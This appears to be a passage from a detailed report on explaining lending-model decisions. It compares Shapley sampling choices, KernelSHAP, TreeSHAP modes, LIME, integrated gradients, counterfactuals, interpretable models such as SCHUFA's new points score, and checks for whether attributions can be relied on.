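Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue for conditional sampling. Marginal sampling combines values from different people, which can produce impossible files, such as one whose debt ratio contradicts its debts and income. The model was never trained on such files, so its outputs on them may be meaningless, but they are still included in the average. Frye and colleagues created data in which five of 20 features made certain records unusual. Marginal sampling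 failed to give those five features the five largest contributions in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two-thirds at the highest. Conditional sampling made far fewer errors. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland raise the same objection to marginal sampling in risk management.

Their other argument concerns discrimination. When x2 is a copy of x1, the models f = x1 and f = x2 give each real applicant the same result as each other, but marginal sampling gives all the credit to whichever input the formula contains. If x2 recorded an applicant's sex and x1 stood in for it perfectly, a lender could reduce the contribution of sex to zero by using x1 instead, without changing any decision. Frye and colleagues did something close to this when they trained a neural network on census data to predict whether people earned over $50,000, then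 adjusted it to depend less on sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. Under marginal sampling the contribution of sex fell to zero, while conditional sampling gave similar explanations for both networks. An auditor therefore cannot treat a zero under marginal sampling as proof that sex, or something closely correlated with it, has no effect on the model's decisions.

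Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal sampling, which they call "true to the model", and conditional sampling, which they call "true to the data", depends on what the explanation is for. Their lending example uses LendingClub loans and a logistic regression that predicts default. For each applicant, they changed up to ten features to their average values, starting with the feature that had the largest contribution. Predicted risk fell much further when they used marginal sampling to rank the features. This partly follows from the method, because marginal sampling ranks features by how much the prediction changes when they move to the average. But the example does show that a ranking from conditional sampling can direct an applicant towards features that have no effect on her score.

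Their other example favours conditional sampling. They took gene data from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and trained a model that tends to keep only a few features from a correlated group. Conditional sampling recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped. This suited the researchers, who wanted to learn about biology rather than about the model, but a lender that has to explain a refusal needs to know what its particular model did.

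The 2023 paper *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* disputes part of this division. It argues that conditional sampling is true to both the model and the data, and shows how to split the resulting contributions into a direct effect and an effect through related features. It still favors marginal sampling in court and conditional sampling in a hospital, which is close to Chen and colleagues' position.

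Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22 because they consider both options flawed. They agree that marginal sampling relies on unrealistic files, but argue that conditional sampling makes the result depend on which features the analyst lists. In the copy example, x1 receives 0.25 if the analyst lists both inputs but 0.5 if she leaves out x2, although the model is effectively the same. Adding a redundant feature can also change the contribution of a feature unrelated to it. They conclude that Shapley values are not a good general measure of feature importance.

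Conditional sampling is also hard to do. If nobody else in the data shares any of an applicant's exact values, she is her own only match, and Sundararajan and Najmi show that all features then get equal contributions. An analyst has to estimate what similar people would look like, and *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes these estimates as non-trivial.

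Conditional sampling can also reverse the direction of a feature's effect. Sundararajan and Najmi use the model f = 100x + y and three equally likely cases, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The output always rises with y, but when x is 1, conditional sampling gives y a contribution of about +16 if y is 0 and about −8 if y is 1. A lender would struggle to explain why a worse value on a risk factor counted in the applicant's favour.

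Marginal sampling or a fixed baseline is the better starting point for explaining a refusal. Conditional sampling can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use but that duplicates one it does, and citing that feature would not meet Regulation B's requirement of accurate reasons. Conditional sampling is more useful to an auditor looking for a feature that stands in for a protected characteristic, though Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis can also find one.

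### Why exact computation is slow, and how KernelSHAP avoids it

Each feature is either in a set or out of it, so n features produce 2ⁿ sets, called coalitions. The loan example has eight coalitions. A model with 20 features has 1,048,576, and one with 30 has more than a billion. With marginal sampling, the lender also has to run the model for each coalition once for every person in the background group.

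KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression and works with any model. It fits a linear function

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is in the set and 0 if it is not. The method chooses the contributions φ that minimise the squared differences between g and v(S), and weights each set by

π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so g has to match the baseline output and the applicant's output exactly. Among the other sets, the smallest and largest count most. With ten features, a set of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a set of five has a weight of about 0.0014. Lundberg and Lee proved that this weighting recovers the Shapley values.

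In the loan example, each of the six sets between empty and full has a weight of 1/3. With contributions of 25, 20 and 5, four of the six predicted scores are five points too high and the other two are exact, so the squared errors sum to 100. No other division of the 50 points gives a smaller sum. The fixed-order answer of 20, 25 and 5, for example, gives four exact scores and two that are ten points too high, for a sum of 200.

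For larger models, KernelSHAP samples the feature sets, so its results are estimates that can vary between runs. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using conditional sampling to fill in missing feature values, but assumed that features were independent to make the calculation practical, so KernelSHAP uses marginal sampling. Janzing and colleagues regard marginal sampling as the correct method and warn against trying to "improve" it by estimating the conditional version.

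### TreeSHAP and its two modes

Many credit models are collections of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to the applicant's features and ends at a leaf, which holds a number, and the model adds up the numbers from all its trees. TreeSHAP uses the fact that a feature can affect the result only where a tree tests it, so many sets of features lead to the same leaf. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes how the algorithm moves down each tree once, tracking the proportion of all possible sets that reaches each leaf. Because Shapley values are additive, it can then sum each feature's contributions over the trees. The running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with each extra feature. The result is exact for whichever value function the chosen TreeSHAP mode uses.

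The original mode, often called path-dependent, needs no background group. When a tree splits on a missing feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way. The interventional mode draws the missing values from a background group, which is marginal sampling.

The two modes can give different main reasons. Suppose the lender writes its rule as a tree that first asks about the debt ratio and then, if it is high, about a missed payment. The output is 1 for refuse and 0 for approve. Of 100 past applicants, 40 had a high debt ratio, and 20 of those had missed a payment. Six of the other 60 had also missed one. For an applicant with both marks, the results are:

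| Method | Neither known | Only debt ratio known | Only missed payment known | Contribution of debt ratio | Contribution of missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent mode | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| TreeSHAP, interventional mode | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| True conditional sampling | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

The path-dependent mode gives the debt ratio as the main reason, while the interventional mode gives the missed payment. Kumar and colleagues classify the path-dependent mode as conditional. In this example, it matches conditional sampling when only the debt ratio is known, because the tree splits on that first and the later branch counts cover only people with high debts. When only the missed payment is known, the mode still weights the debt branches by the share of all applicants with high debts, as marginal sampling would.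 Frye and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model of drug use, where TreeSHAP was closer to marginal than to conditional sampling and gave extra credit to features near the top of the trees.

The order of the questions can therefore change the explanation without changing any decision. If the question about the missed payment came first, the tree would refuse the same people, but the path-dependent mode would give 0.15 to the debt ratio and 0.65 to the missed payment. The interventional results would stay the same. This is a strong reason to use the interventional mode for refusals, if the lender can justify its background group.

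### The settings to choose

Before running any of these algorithms, a lender has to choose which output to explain. The debt ratio, missed payment and new account contributed 25, 20 and 5 to the applicant's score against the baseline with no marks. Their contributions to her refusal, with 1 for refuse and 0 for approve, are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Explaining the score suits a developer or loan officer who wants to see everything that moved it. Explaining the decision is better for a refusal notice, because it leaves out the new account, which contributed nothing to the refusal.

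The choice between a single baseline and a group depends on whether there is a natural comparison. A single baseline is quick to compute and easy to describe. *Explaining Risks* (2025) also prefers it for financial models because it preserves more of the desired properties than other versions of the Shapley value. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions in work that included fraud review, and warns that the results are highly sensitive to the analyst's choice of baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging over a group when no single baseline is compelling. For a US refusal notice, the comparison also has to fit the rules on selecting principal reasons.

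Whoever computes the Shapley values must also choose the form of the features. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) explained one person's result from an income model twice. When they replaced exact ages with 12 age ranges, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth, although the model had not changed. The safest choice is the form the model receives, fixed before anyone sees the results. When a model uses several yes-or-no inputs for one characteristic, as is common with race, Hwang and colleagues add up their contributions to get the characteristic's total effect.

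Exact computation is best for models with few features, and TreeSHAP is best for models made of trees. KernelSHAP is a practical option for other models, but the lender should repeat the calculation with more sampled feature sets until the order of the main reasons stops changing. A correct sum doesn't show that the individual contributions are accurate, because KernelSHAP forces them to add up to the total.

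## Using LIME, gradients, counterfactuals or an interpretable model

Like KernelSHAP, LIME fits a linear function to a model's outputs, but it gives the most weight to cases that resemble the applicant's. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). Gradient methods use the derivatives of a neural network. A lender can also use a counterfactual explanation or an interpretable model.

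### How LIME works

LIME needs no access to the inside of a model, only the ability to run it. It has four steps:

1. Perturb: make many altered copies of the applicant's file by changing some of its features.
2. Query: run the model on each copy and record the output.
3. Weight: give each copy a weight, which is higher the closer the copy is to the original file.
4. Fit: find the linear model with only a few features that best matches the weighted outputs, and report its coefficients.

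The explanation of the output for a file x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the model, G is the set of simple models to choose from, πₓ(z) is the weight of copy z, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. L measures how badly g matches f near x. For linear models it is the weighted squared error, Σ πₓ(z) [f(z) − g(z)]². Ribeiro and colleagues set the weight to exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance between the two files and σ controls the width of the neighbourhood. The penalty usually takes the form of a cap on the number of features. A cap of two would remove the new account from the loan applicant's explanation.

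LIME's altered copies of a text leave out some of the words, and its copies of an image blank out patches of neighbouring pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, and LIME showed that it relied on the snow. Ten of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier before seeing the explanations, and three did afterwards. This is good evidence that LIME can help developers find a gross fault, but it does not show that its coefficients are precise enough to rank the reasons for a refusal.

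### How the neighbourhood changes the weights

The loan example has only eight possible files, so LIME can use all of them. Suppose the lender gives each file a weight of 1, then multiplies that weight by q for every feature that differs from the applicant's. Her own file keeps a weight of 1, and the file with none of the three marks gets q³. A small q corresponds to a small σ, and so a narrow neighbourhood.

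| q | Debt ratio (D) | Missed payment (M) | New account (N) | Linear model's score for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 20 | 5 | 57.5 |
| 0.25 | 28 | 23 | 5 | 59.6 |
| Approaching 0 | 30 | 25 | 5 | 60 |

The change comes only from the ten joint points for debt and a missed payment. Let p = 1/(1 + q), the weighted share of files that have any given mark. The best-fitting coefficients are 20 + 10p for D, 15 + 10p for M and 5 for N. When q = 1, p is a half, so D and M each get five of the joint points. As q approaches 0, p approaches 1 and each share approaches ten, because removing either mark from the applicant's file would remove all ten joint points.

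The order of the reasons stays the same here, but it can change with the width. If a new account added 27 points to the score instead of 5, it would rank first at q = 1 and second, behind the debt ratio, at q = 0.25, even though the model would be the same. LIME does not determine the correct width, so a lender should choose it before seeing any results and record the choice. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) also mentions concerns about LIME's stability, since its results can vary from one random sample of copies to the next.

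A LIME coefficient is a slope, the average difference that a mark makes to the score within the neighbourhood, whereas a Shapley value is a share of the gap between the applicant's output and the baseline output. LIME coefficients therefore have no fixed total. Their sum is 56 at q = 0.25 and approaches 60 as q approaches 0, although only 50 points separate the applicant from someone with no marks.

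At q = 1, LIME and Shapley values agree, but only because no more than two marks interact at a time in this formula. If the formula added another 12 points for having all three marks, each mark would gain four points under Shapley values and three under LIME. A lender that uses LIME should not tell an applicant that her debts accounted for 25 of the 50 points.

### Gradients for images and text

A lender with access to a neural network's internals can calculate how sensitive the output is to each input. Gradient saliency does this with the derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output F changes when input i changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used these derivatives in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) to map which pixels most affected an image classifier's output.

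Calculating gradients for text takes an extra step, because a word can't change by a small amount. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The analyst calculates the derivative of the model's output, such as its probability of writing "refuse" next, with respect to each of those numbers, then combines the derivatives into one score per token.

A derivative measures only how the model's output responds to small changes in the input. Suppose a model's risk score rises with the first missed payment and then levels off. For an applicant with five missed payments, the derivative with respect to missed payments is zero, even though they raised her score.

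Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with this by averaging the derivatives along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the distance travelled along the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The contributions sum to F(x) − F(x′). Software approximates the integral by adding up the derivatives at points along the line.

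Integrated gradients can be calculated by hand for the loan formula if D, M and N can take values between 0 and 1. With a baseline of no marks, all three equal α along the line from the baseline to the applicant's file. The derivative for D is 20 + 10α, which averages 25. The derivative for M is 15 + 10α, which averages 20, and the derivative for N is always 5. These averages are the same as the Shapley values. Plain gradients at the applicant's own file would give 30, 25 and 5, as LIME does in its narrowest neighbourhood. On a neural network, integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ.

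The usual baseline for an image is all black. The formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so black pixels get a contribution of zero. If a dark area on a medical scan led the model to its diagnosis, a black baseline could hide that from the doctor, so an analyst should also try other baselines, such as a blurred copy of the scan. For text, the usual baseline is an embedding of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any real word. Most points on the line don't correspond to real text either, so the method relies on the model's behaviour on inputs unlike anything in its training. Frye and colleagues made a similar objection to marginal sampling.

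Gradients don't help explain decision trees, because a tree's output is flat except where it jumps. They are also usually unavailable to a lender that uses a language model hosted by another company and receives only its text. Even a lender with full access has to interpret the scores carefully, because if the model writes a chain of thought before its verdict, the scores may attribute the word "refuse" largely to the model's own sentences instead of the loan file.

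### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, set out how to find a counterfactual explanation. The lender searches for a file x′ that is close to the applicant's file x but produces the desired output y′. It minimises

λ [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

and increases λ until the output is near enough to y′. The distance d divides the change in each feature by a measure of how much that feature varies among people. Without this scaling, a change of one euro in income would count as much as one missed payment.

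In the loan example, the search finds that removing either the missed payment (a score of 35) or the high debt ratio (30) would get the applicant the loan. An older account (55) would not be enough.

Both successful counterfactuals are true, and each changes one feature, so the lender cannot choose between them by counting changes. A lender that mentions only the missed payment gives an accurate explanation, but the applicant will not learn that she could also qualify by reducing her debts. With three features the lender can list every minimal change. With hundreds of features there may be far too many to list, so the lender has to decide which ones to show.

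Some counterfactuals are of no practical use to the applicant. She can pay off debts, but she cannot undo a missed payment, although the mark will disappear once the payment is more than a year old. Excluding features that people cannot change, such as age, from the search makes the advice more useful, but it can conceal discrimination. If the lender would have approved the applicant had she been ten years younger, she cannot change her age, but she may well want to challenge the decision in court.

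Counterfactuals change features one at a time, but in real life the features are connected. Someone who sells her car to pay off a loan may lose her job because she can no longer drive to work. The lender may also change its cut-off before she reapplies, so it should not present a counterfactual as a promise of approval.

A big advantage of counterfactuals is that a lender can check them directly by running the altered file through the model. With a language model, the lender should run the file many times, because the recommendation can vary by chance. A counterfactual that passes this check is correct however complicated the model is, but it leaves out most of how the model works.

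### The case for an interpretable model

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) argues that organisations should not use opaque models for high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one would do. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case could replace it. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the organisation may not know which ones.

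This argument is strongest against LIME, which replaces the model with an approximation. It is weaker against a counterfactual that the lender has checked, because such a counterfactual is incomplete but not wrong.

Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful features, many models often predict about equally well, and she argues that some of them are likely to be simple. Her best-known example is about COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. On data from Florida, a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS.

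Interpretable models do not have to be that short. An explainable boosting machine has the form

score = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where each fᵢ is a curve for one feature and each fᵢⱼ is a table for a pair of features. For a yes-or-no decision, the software converts this total into a probability. It learns the curves from many small decision trees, each of which uses a single feature, and then adds a limited number of pairs. Anyone can plot the results and read off an applicant's points. The lender's scoring formula already has this form. The ten joint points have their own term, so the lender can report them as the effect of debt and a missed payment together, without having to divide them.

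Curves like these can also expose faults. Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained a similar model to predict deaths from pneumonia, and it predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Hospitals had treated those patients more intensively, so more of them survived. Doctors could see the error and remove the asthma term before anyone used the model to send patients home.

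Rudin's argument for interpretable models faces several objections. A model with a hundred curves is readable one curve at a time, but few people could follow it as a whole. When two features are closely related, training may divide their effect between two curves almost arbitrarily. Interpretable models are also much harder to build for scans or free text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself.

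Finance professionals may put accuracy and compliance before transparency. Evite and colleagues interviewed 20 of them, including executives, developers and regulators, and found that they treated both as preconditions and saw a system without them as a liability, however transparent it was. So the case for interpretable models in lending depends largely on how much accuracy lenders lose by using them.

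For tabular data, using an interpretable model often reduces accuracy only slightly. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model, the family that includes explainable boosting machines, with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 training runs, it found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Evite and colleagues cite finance research by Dessain, Bentaleb and Vinas that also found a low "cost of explainability" for some models.

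Newer opaque models may widen the accuracy gap. Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, reported that their pre-trained neural network, TabPFN, outperformed earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Averages over many datasets cannot show how much accuracy a particular lender would lose by using an interpretable model, and even a small drop can be expensive on a large loan book. A lender can find out by training an explainable boosting machine alongside its preferred model and comparing both on applicants from a later period. If the difference is negligible, the lender has little reason to keep the opaque model.

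### SCHUFA's points-based score

Germany now has an interpretable credit score on a national scale. The credit bureau SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. In March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a score from 100 to 999, which it calculates by adding up the points for twelve criteria. Consumers and companies see the same score.

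mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* lists the criteria with their maximum points, which add up to exactly 999. The largest is payment history. SCHUFA awards 264 points to someone with no payment default, 100 to someone who has just settled one, 135 a year after settlement and 152 after two years. While a default is still unpaid, it calculates no score.

A consumer can work out counterfactuals from these figures by hand. Someone with 700 points, which SCHUFA classes as "acceptable", would gain 38 from an identity check and move up to "good", which starts at 709. Other changes are harder to make. Consumers get the full 69 points for their oldest bank account only if it is at least 20 years old, and another 55 points only if they have a mortgage.

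The new score is a real example of an interpretable model, but it doesn't explain a bank's decision, because banks also consider income and other factors. Many companies also still use the older scores. According to an undated SCHUFA page, *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, about 25% of the companies that used its industry scores had switched. SCHUFA expected about half of its customers to be using the new score by the end of 2026, and its transition period runs until the end of 2028.

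SCHUFA also sells information that the new score does not include. Mittelstand-Nachrichten's *Schufa-Transparenzoffensive* summarises an investigation by the Süddeutsche Zeitung and the broadcaster NDR, which found that SCHUFA had offered banks a separate mortgage score since summer 2025. Consumers could not see it in SCHUFA's app. SCHUFA replied that it had never promised a single score and would publish the mortgage score's criteria once it became relevant to consumers. So far there are about 300 mortgage scores a week, compared with 300,000 of the new score.

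Business customers can also buy data from a pool of up to 40 further features, such as how many loans a person has, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026). The article accepts that a bank should not judge a €500,000 mortgage like a €5,000 consumer loan, but criticises SCHUFA's approach. A consumer who adds up her twelve criteria correctly may still not know why she was refused.

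Publishing the points has not made the score clear to everyone. vzbv analysed complaints to consumer advice centres from March to May 2026. Some people said they could not tell why their score had fallen, and received only general replies when they asked. Others objected to the criteria. One man with over €300,000 available and no debts had a score of 695, and another consumer asked what his flat had to do with his finances. The centres had picked out striking cases, so the report cannot show how common such problems are. But showing how the points add up cannot resolve the second kind of complaint, because it concerns whether the criteria are justified.

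There is little evidence here on whether the simpler score is less accurate. *Neuer SCHUFA-Score stuft viele Verbraucher deutlich schlechter ein* reports SCHUFA's figures, in which about 83% of people stayed in the same class, 9% moved up and 8% moved down. These figures measure agreement with the old score, not how well either score predicts default.

The law may also require changes to the criteria. Since 20 November 2026, section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act has restricted the data that credit scores may use. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* reports that the excluded data include age, sex and addresses, but that it is unclear whether this covers how long someone has lived at an address. SCHUFA's published criteria give up to 94 points for that, which outsiders could not have seen if the model were opaque. Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich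 des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a resolution of the German data protection authorities, interprets the section as applying directly only to automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, but the authorities still expect companies to take its restrictions into account when they justify other scoring.

A list of numbers does not necessarily satisfy the right to an explanation. On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on four claims about SCHUFA's older scores. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* reports that the right depends on whether the score largely determined a company's decision. If it did, the tables of scores and probabilities that SCHUFA sent the claimants in 2023 would not be enough. If a company refuses a consumer soon after SCHUFA sends it a score, there is a presumption in the consumer's favour, which SCHUFA can rebut.

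The choice of method therefore depends on both the model and the duty:

| Method | Models it suits | Duty it can help with | What the lender still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Models of tabular data, especially collections of trees | Principal reasons under Regulation B | Justify the baseline and turn the scores into accurate reasons |
| LIME | Any model the lender can query | Helping staff interpret output under AI Act Article 14 | Fix the neighbourhood in advance and repeat the run |
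| Integrated gradients | Neural networks for images or text, with access to their internals | Helping staff interpret output under AI Act Article 14 | Try several baselines and explain what the highlighted pixels or words mean |
| Counterfactual explanation | Any model the lender can rerun on altered files | Information about the logic under GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Describe the procedure, and say which changes are realistic |
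| Interpretable model | Models of tabular data with meaningful features | GDPR Article 15(1)(h), Regulation B and AI Act Article 13 | Put the relevant terms in plain language and explain how the score affected the decision |

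## Checking whether an attribution can be relied on

For most lending decisions, nobody knows how much each feature truly contributed, so a lender has to test its attributions indirectly. Researchers often skip this step. A review by Zafar and Wu, cited in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (Uddin and Aziz, 2026), found that more than 80% of papers on explainable fraud detection judged explanations by how well the model predicted fraud. But a model can predict well even when the explanation of its decision is wrong. Five checks can expose an unreliable attribution, although passing all of them doesn't prove that it is correct.

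### Repeating the calculation

The easiest check is to explain the same decision several times with the same model, changing only the random seed. The lender then increases the number of samples and draws a new background group. The attribution fails the check if the main reasons change order or sign.

Suppose the lender estimates the loan applicant's Shapley values from a random sample of orders instead of all six. The correct contributions to her score are 25 for the debt ratio and 20 for the missed payment. In any single order, whichever of the two comes second gets the ten joint points, so an estimate from one order wrongly ranks the missed payment first half the time. This error occurs in about 19% of runs with five orders and fewer than 1% with 20.

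More orders do not help if the background group is too small. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with its existing customers, 10% of whom have a high debt ratio and none of whom has any other mark. Over all these customers, the contributions average 22.5 for the debt ratio and 20.5 for the missed payment. A random background of ten customers reverses that ranking 26% of the time, because two customers with high debt ratios are enough. A background of 100 reverses it about 2% of the time. Interventional TreeSHAP has the same problem because it also needs a background group, even though its arithmetic is exact.

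Uddin and Aziz measured stability for several models they trained on 590,540 online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. They ranked each model's features by SHAP importance in 30 random subsamples of 200 transactions. They then calculated Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. XGBoost, a collection of decision trees, scored 0.99. An LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, scored 0.50, and a transformer scored 0.51. Each subsample contained different transactions, so some of this variation may reflect real differences between them. A lender would need to keep the cases fixed to isolate random error.

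A fourth model, a graph neural network, scored a perfect 1.00, but its explanations ranked 64 internal numbers instead of the 431 transaction features. Those numbers have no plain meaning, so the ranking is no use in a refusal notice even though it is stable.

Explanations can also vary because the model is unstable. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) combined five models to predict default, using a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. They sorted the applicants whose predictions they had explained into five groups and found that feature contributions within a group typically varied by more than their average size. But changing the inputs by 1% also moved the predicted probability of default by nearly eight percentage points on average. Even perfectly accurate explanations of such a model would differ between similar applicants, so more sampling cannot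 solve the problem.

If two reasons keep swapping places no matter how many samples the lender uses, they are too close to rank, and the lender should treat them as equally important.

### Comparing methods

The next check is to explain the decision with a second method. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

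All but one of the data scientists said that the raw values from different methods were not comparable. Instead, they checked whether the methods gave the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. One of them described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one explanation but weighed against it according to another.

Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two lists have in common. Rank agreement is the share that also have the same position in both lists. In the earlier example of a lender's decision tree, the two modes of TreeSHAP ranked the debt ratio and the missed payment in opposite orders. With k = 2, feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 0. The difference in order might not matter to a lender that reports both reasons, but it would matter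 to one that reports only the first.

The researchers then compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed across different kinds of model. They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

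Pratama and Tseng found a similar conflict in their credit model. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but only one of their top three. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. SHAP's top feature, loan size relative to income, ranked third under LIME.

The two methods put 20 of the 28 pairs of shared features in the same order and eight in the opposite order, a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.43. With only eight shared features, chance could easily produce a correlation of this size (p = 0.18). Pratama and Tseng averaged SHAP over 100 applicants but LIME over only 50, which may account for some of the difference. Their system averaged the two sets of scores, which they now consider hard to defend. They suggest combining the sets of top features instead, without relying on their order.

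LIME and SHAP measure different things, so a disagreement between them does not show that either is wrong. A disagreement between two SHAP algorithms is more worrying. Uddin and Aziz used KernelSHAP and DeepExplainer, a SHAP algorithm for neural networks, to explain their LSTM's predictions for 200 transactions. The two feature rankings had a correlation of only 0.49. Both algorithms approximate Shapley values, so at least one was inaccurate unless they used different background groups.

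If two methods give different reasons for a refusal, the lender can change each disputed feature and rerun the model to see which ones affect the decision. Agreement between methods is reassuring but not conclusive. For example, KernelSHAP and LIME both run the model on artificial files, so unrealistic files could distort both explanations.

### Re-encoding the features

An attribution can also depend on how the analyst records the features. To check this, the lender explains the decision using each feature exactly as the model receives it, then repeats the explanation with other reasonable ranges and categories. The attribution fails the check if a main reason drops down the list or disappears.

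In the income example where age fell from first place to fifth, Hwang and colleagues kept the same classifier but replaced the person's exact age with the median age in its range. SHAP was therefore explaining a slightly different record from the original.

In another of their experiments, age moved by as many as 20 places in the importance ranking, but there they trained a new classifier for each way of grouping ages. This is weaker evidence against SHAP, because the new classifiers may really have used age differently.

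Merging categories can have a similar effect. Hwang and colleagues studied a model that predicted whether people had public health insurance. When they put White and Black people into a single category for the explanation, the importance of race fell almost to zero, although the model had not changed. For 98% of people, the contributions still added up to the original prediction, so checking the total would not have revealed the problem. An auditor who receives data with merged categories should ask for the original version.

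Researchers have also shown that people who control a model or its data can deliberately make explanations misleading, so auditors should be able to calculate attributions themselves.

### Randomising the model

An attribution should change if the model changes. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the explanations before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Some methods, including guided backpropagation, produced similar maps even when the network had lost what it had learned. These maps mostly showed the edges in the image, so they could look convincing without explaining the model.

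Later researchers disputed how much the test proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that some of the failures came from the image tasks that Adebayo and colleagues had chosen, not from the methods. Binder and colleagues (2023) noted that randomising a network from its output layer downwards preserves some of its earlier behaviour, so a good explanation should not change completely. They also showed that uninformative maps can easily score well. Failing the test is therefore a reason to investigate a method, and passing it is only weak evidence in the method's favour.

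A lender can run a simple test of an attribution method by shuffling the outcomes in its training data, retraining the model and explaining the new model's decision on the same applicant. If the list of reasons hardly changes, it may reflect the applicant's file instead of the model. The cause could also be a software error, such as explaining a saved copy of the old model. Exact Shapley values should pass easily, because their sum has to match the new model's output.

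### Deleting the top-ranked features

The last check is to replace the top-ranked features with neutral values, separately and together, and rerun the model. For the loan applicant, removing the high debt ratio lowers the score by 30 points, removing the missed payment by 25 and removing the new account by 5. The first two drops exceed the Shapley values because each includes all ten points that the two features contribute jointly. The order is the same, so the attribution passes. It would fail if removing a feature near the bottom of the list had a larger effect than removing one near the top.

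Removing features only one at a time can make a good attribution look wrong. If the lender refused everyone with a high debt ratio or a missed payment, and the applicant had both, the refusal would change only if both were removed.

Uddin and Aziz ran this check over many transactions and measured the change in AUC, the probability that a model scores a random fraudulent transaction above a random legitimate one.

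| Features removed | Fall in AUC, XGBoost | Fall in AUC, LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Top 10 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Top 15 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The XGBoost results are what one would expect from a sound ranking, since each further removal did more damage. The LSTM results are erratic, since removing ten features did much less damage than removing the first five.

The paper also reports the opposite test, keeping only the top features, but this did not distinguish the models. It describes the LSTM's score of 0.49 with five features as near chance, although XGBoost scored 0.50.

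The results may have been erratic because SHAP ranked the LSTM's features badly, or because the LSTM responded strangely to transactions with missing information. The second possibility is the main objection to deletion tests. As with marginal sampling, the altered file may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may not show how much the model relied on the feature.

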